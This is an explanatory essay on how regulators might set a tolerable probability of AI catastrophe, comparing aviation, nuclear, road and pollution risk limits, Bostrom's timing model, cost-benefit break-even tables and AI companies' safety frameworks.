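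The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published also cites Arthur Compton, a physicist who decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The engineer compares this limit with a 5% chance of extinction from AI, the lower median in a survey of researchers. He roughly guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a huge investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might together cut the risk a thousandfold at best. That would leave a risk of 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit.

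The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is hard to transfer to AI because it applies to each hour of flight. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) converts it to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. An AI system running all year at this limit would have a yearly risk of about 9 in a million. But if the limit applied separately to each of a million copies, it would allow about nine catastrophes a year. An hourly limit makes sense for aircraft because a crash destroys one aircraft and the others keep flying, but a limit on extinction has to cover all AI systems together.

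There is also no obvious reason to pick aviation as the precedent for AI. The strictest American standard is the ban on any food additive that causes cancer, and applying that zero-risk standard to AI would mean prohibiting it. Airlines can meet their standard at fares that passengers will pay, while nobody knows what it would cost to make advanced AI equally safe. Where safety costs more, even a government that values every life equally will leave more risk in place. Zamalloa-Chion doesn't want regulators to demand "fake low probabilities", and thinks abundant caution matters more than precise estimates.

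### Roads, benefits and the cost of delay

A limit based on the American road death rate, about 1 in 10,000 a year, would be looser. Society accepts that risk because people want to travel, so demanding far less risk from a technology that might cure most diseases looks inconsistent. Regulators have used similar reasoning. According to Koessler and colleagues, HSE considered the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal.

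The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a detailed case that delay costs lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy if:

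(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off is 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances, so waiting can help people. The best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes more waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. Giving less weight to later years of life generally lengthens the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

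In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that choosing the best timeline would require weighing other important factors.

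The 97% figure also applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. A government could instead wait a year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of them, the delay would need to lower that chance by more than 0.08 points.

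Models that weigh AI's benefits against its risks are no more consistent than the precedents. Growiec and Prettner calculate that the highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction when AI takes over is 0.28%, about 350 times lower than Bostrom's 97%.

Shipping regulators have a method that accounts for benefits without modelling the distant future. They used airline revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. If the ratio were one death for every $2 billion of revenue, an AI industry with annual revenue of $200 billion could cause 100 expected deaths a year. This would limit the yearly probability of an event that kills 8 billion people to 1 in 80 million. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue misses benefits such as scientific advances. But even if AI's true benefits were a thousand times its revenue, the limit would be 1 in 80,000, which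 is below the road death rate.

### If no precedent has authority

When precedents conflict this much, a regulator might decide to ignore them all. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that many uses of AI have neither an accident record nor a consensus on acceptable failure rates, so public deliberation has to create that consensus. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the choice of tolerance to policymakers, because it considers that choice partly subjective.

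Precedents conflict even within one industry. In Zamalloa-Chion's list, the United States and Japan aim to keep the yearly chance of a large release from a nuclear reactor below 1 in 100,000, while France and Russia aim for 1 in 10 million.

Still, the conflict affects a decision only if the risk from AI lies between the limits. The table spreads each forecast from the previous section evenly over the period it covers, then compares the resulting yearly risk with HSE's ceiling for the public (100 in a million) and EPA's ceiling for air pollutants (about 1.4 in a million).

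| Forecast | Yearly risk per million | HSE ceiling | EPA ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as a civilisation-ending asteroid | 1.4 | Below | About equal |
| Superforecasters | 11 | Below | Above |
| Specialists | 390 | Above | Above |
| Jones's main case | 1,000 | Above | Above |
| Ord's figure | 1,000 | Above | Above |

The last three forecasts exceed both ceilings, so anyone who believes them can reject the present level of risk without deciding which regulator is right. The choice between ceilings matters only for someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure. The practical disagreement is therefore more about how dangerous AI is than about how much danger to accept.

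### Precedents that resemble AI

A regulator can also ask why each limit was set where it is, and use only the limits whose reasons apply to AI. An AI catastrophe would kill a great many people at once who had never agreed to the risk. It would be irreversible, and estimates of its probability are poor.

Workers and astronauts consent to their risks, so the ceiling for workers and NASA's limit for astronauts can't serve as precedents for AI. Consent also weakens the comparison with roads. The remaining precedents are the ceilings on risks imposed on the public, which range from 1.4 to 100 in a million a year.

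The number of deaths AI could cause is a reason to set a lower risk limit, but existing formulas produce useless limits at this scale. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 1 in 100,000 divided by N². For 8 billion deaths, that is less than 1 in 10²². British transport regulation treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 80 billion for 8 billion deaths. Nobody could show that any powerful technology meets such limits, and officials designed the original rules for accidents that most of the country would survive.

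Koessler and colleagues also recommend a larger safety margin when harm is more serious and harder to reverse, but they don't say how much larger. Compton's limit of 3 in a million is the closest precedent for a risk to everyone. He alone set it, as a condition for staying in his job, while fearing that Germany would build the bomb first.

Poor measurement of a risk affects which estimate a regulator should use. The EPA compares its ceiling for air pollutants with a cautious estimate of the risk. A regulator doing the same for AI would compare its ceiling with a figure near the top of the credible range, such as the specialists' forecast.

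Choosing precedents this way reduces the range from a thousandfold to about seventyfold. A critic can object that the choice of features determines the result. Someone who wanted a looser limit could add "brings large benefits to the people at risk" and include surgery and experimental medicines. The objection is fair, and the best response is to debate the features openly. The benefits of AI clearly matter, but surgery differs from AI in that the patient consents to the risk.

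### Deriving a tolerance from cost

Another approach is to ignore precedents and ask what safeguards cost. With 340 million Americans and a VSL of $10 million, as before, each cut of 1 in a million in the yearly risk is worth $3.4 billion. The reduction needed to justify a safeguard is:

break-even reduction = yearly cost ÷ (number of people × VSL)

Safeguards that cost $300 billion a year, about 1% of American output, break even if they cut the yearly risk by 88 in a million. The table shows the reduction needed, per million, under other assumptions.

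| Lives counted and value per life | $10 billion a year | $300 billion a year | $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans, $2 million | 15 | 441 | 1,471 |
| 340 million Americans, $10 million | 2.9 | 88 | 294 |
| 340 million Americans, $21.3 million | 1.4 | 41 | 138 |
| 8 billion people, $2.7 million | 0.5 | 14 | 46 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, more than the HSE figures do. Cost causes most of the variation, because a hundredfold rise in cost raises the reduction needed a hundredfold, while the American VSLs in the table differ by a factor of 11. But researchers can investigate costs, since a company knows roughly what it spends on testing and security and can estimate the revenue it would lose by delaying a release. Such evidence can narrow the range, whereas more study of existing rules won't reconcile HSE's figures for workers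 and the public.

### Why the cost test sets no ceiling

Officials can use a break-even test to decide when to stop adding safeguards, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose AI poses a 1,000-in-a-million risk of extinction each year, and engineers can offer three sets of safeguards, each added to the one before. The value of each reduction is again based on a population of 340 million and a VSL of $10 million.

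| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Reduction per million | Value of the reduction | Risk left per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | 600 | $2,040 billion | 400 |
| B | $100 billion | 250 | $850 billion | 150 |
| C | $300 billion | 50 | $170 billion | 100 |

The government should adopt A and B but reject C, which costs more than it is worth. That leaves a risk of 150 in a million, or 51,000 expected American deaths a year. The cost-benefit test doesn't show that this remaining risk is tolerable. If engineers had invented only C, it would still fail the test, and the risk would stay at 1,000 in a million.

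A ceiling of 100 in a million would require C, at a cost of about $17.6 million per death prevented. If C did not exist, the ceiling would require companies to stop. Once companies have met the ceiling, it gives them no reason to make further cheap improvements. A cost test would require those improvements, but on its own it can leave people in great danger because safety is expensive.

HSE uses both. Below its ceiling, companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace this approach to a British law of 1974, and report that nuclear, aerospace and shipping regulators elsewhere have adopted it. C costs about 1.8 times its benefit, so a regulator that took "grossly disproportionate" to mean three times the benefit would require C even without a ceiling. Critics call the phrase vague and say the approach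 can stifle innovation.

The government would still have to ask whether AI is worth having at all. With safeguards A and B in place, the remaining expected deaths are valued at $510 billion a year, and the safeguards cost another $130 billion a year. AI would need to bring Americans at least $640 billion a year in benefits to justify both.

### How AI frameworks justify their levels

In 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable". Most companies that have done so use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company adds safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Such a threshold doesn't include an estimate of how likely a disaster would be or a maximum acceptable probability.

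Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 7% for this part of its framework, which referred only to risks that "could cause severe public safety risks". In December 2025 the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

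Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that AI companies chose their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

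Anterola and colleagues propose comparing companies by expected harm. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber losses, against a benchmark of $1 billion. To meet the benchmark, a company would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They present these numbers as illustrations, since many inputs are their own assumptions and they leave out AI's help to defenders.

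The benchmark comes from California's AI safety law. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues apply California's $1 billion to a year's total, though they acknowledge that it refers to a single incident. If all 50 people died, the damage and casualty thresholds would match at $20 million per death, close to HHS's high VSL. The definition specifies which disasters count as catastrophic, but not what probability of them is acceptable. California penalises a company for breaking the company's own framework, so each company still chooses its own risk tolerance.

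Researchers cite other industries' approaches to risk more often than they use them to set a risk tolerance for AI. Campos and colleagues and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both quote the aviation standard, and the latter also quotes Britain's nuclear limits. They cite these examples to show that regulators elsewhere state a number, but neither derives a number for AI from them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly cites early nuclear risk analysis when it criticizes AI frameworks for not adequately answering "How safe is safe enough?"

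Campos and colleagues want developers to justify any significant departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. But those norms differ by a factor of a thousand, so a developer could nearly always find one that it already meets. The requirement would work only if a regulator first chose which norms developers must compare themselves to.

Companies increasingly measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. Suppose each company may add up to 20 in a million to the yearly risk and counts rivals' existing models as part of the baseline. Ten companies that each added 10 in a million would all comply, but together they would add 100 in a million. A limit for AI therefore has to apply to the total, and someone has to divide that limit among companies.

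### When the estimates are poor

Officials can count road deaths, but the AI forecasts compared above differ by a factor of about 700. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons: there have been few incidents to learn from, researchers understand AI systems poorly, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

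Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the probability of disasters that have rarely happened. They break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each from tests and past failures. Touzet and colleagues point out that nuclear and aviation regulators combine such estimates with requirements that don't depend on probability. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI, but developers can't yet provide strong ones because they train a model as a whole instead of designing each part.

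Uncertainty can also put a risk over a limit. Suppose an official is 90% confident that the yearly risk of death from AI is 1 in a million, but sees a 10% chance that it is 1,000 in a million. The average is about 101 in a million, just above HSE's ceiling for the public, even though the official's best guess is one-hundredth of that ceiling. Expected deaths depend on the average, so a company that reported only its best guess would greatly understate the danger.

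A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise against using risk limits alone to decide whether a company may release a model. They would use the limits to help set capability thresholds, which companies would mainly rely on until risk estimates improve. They want regulators to set the limits if possible, because the companies' activities endanger people who have no say in them.
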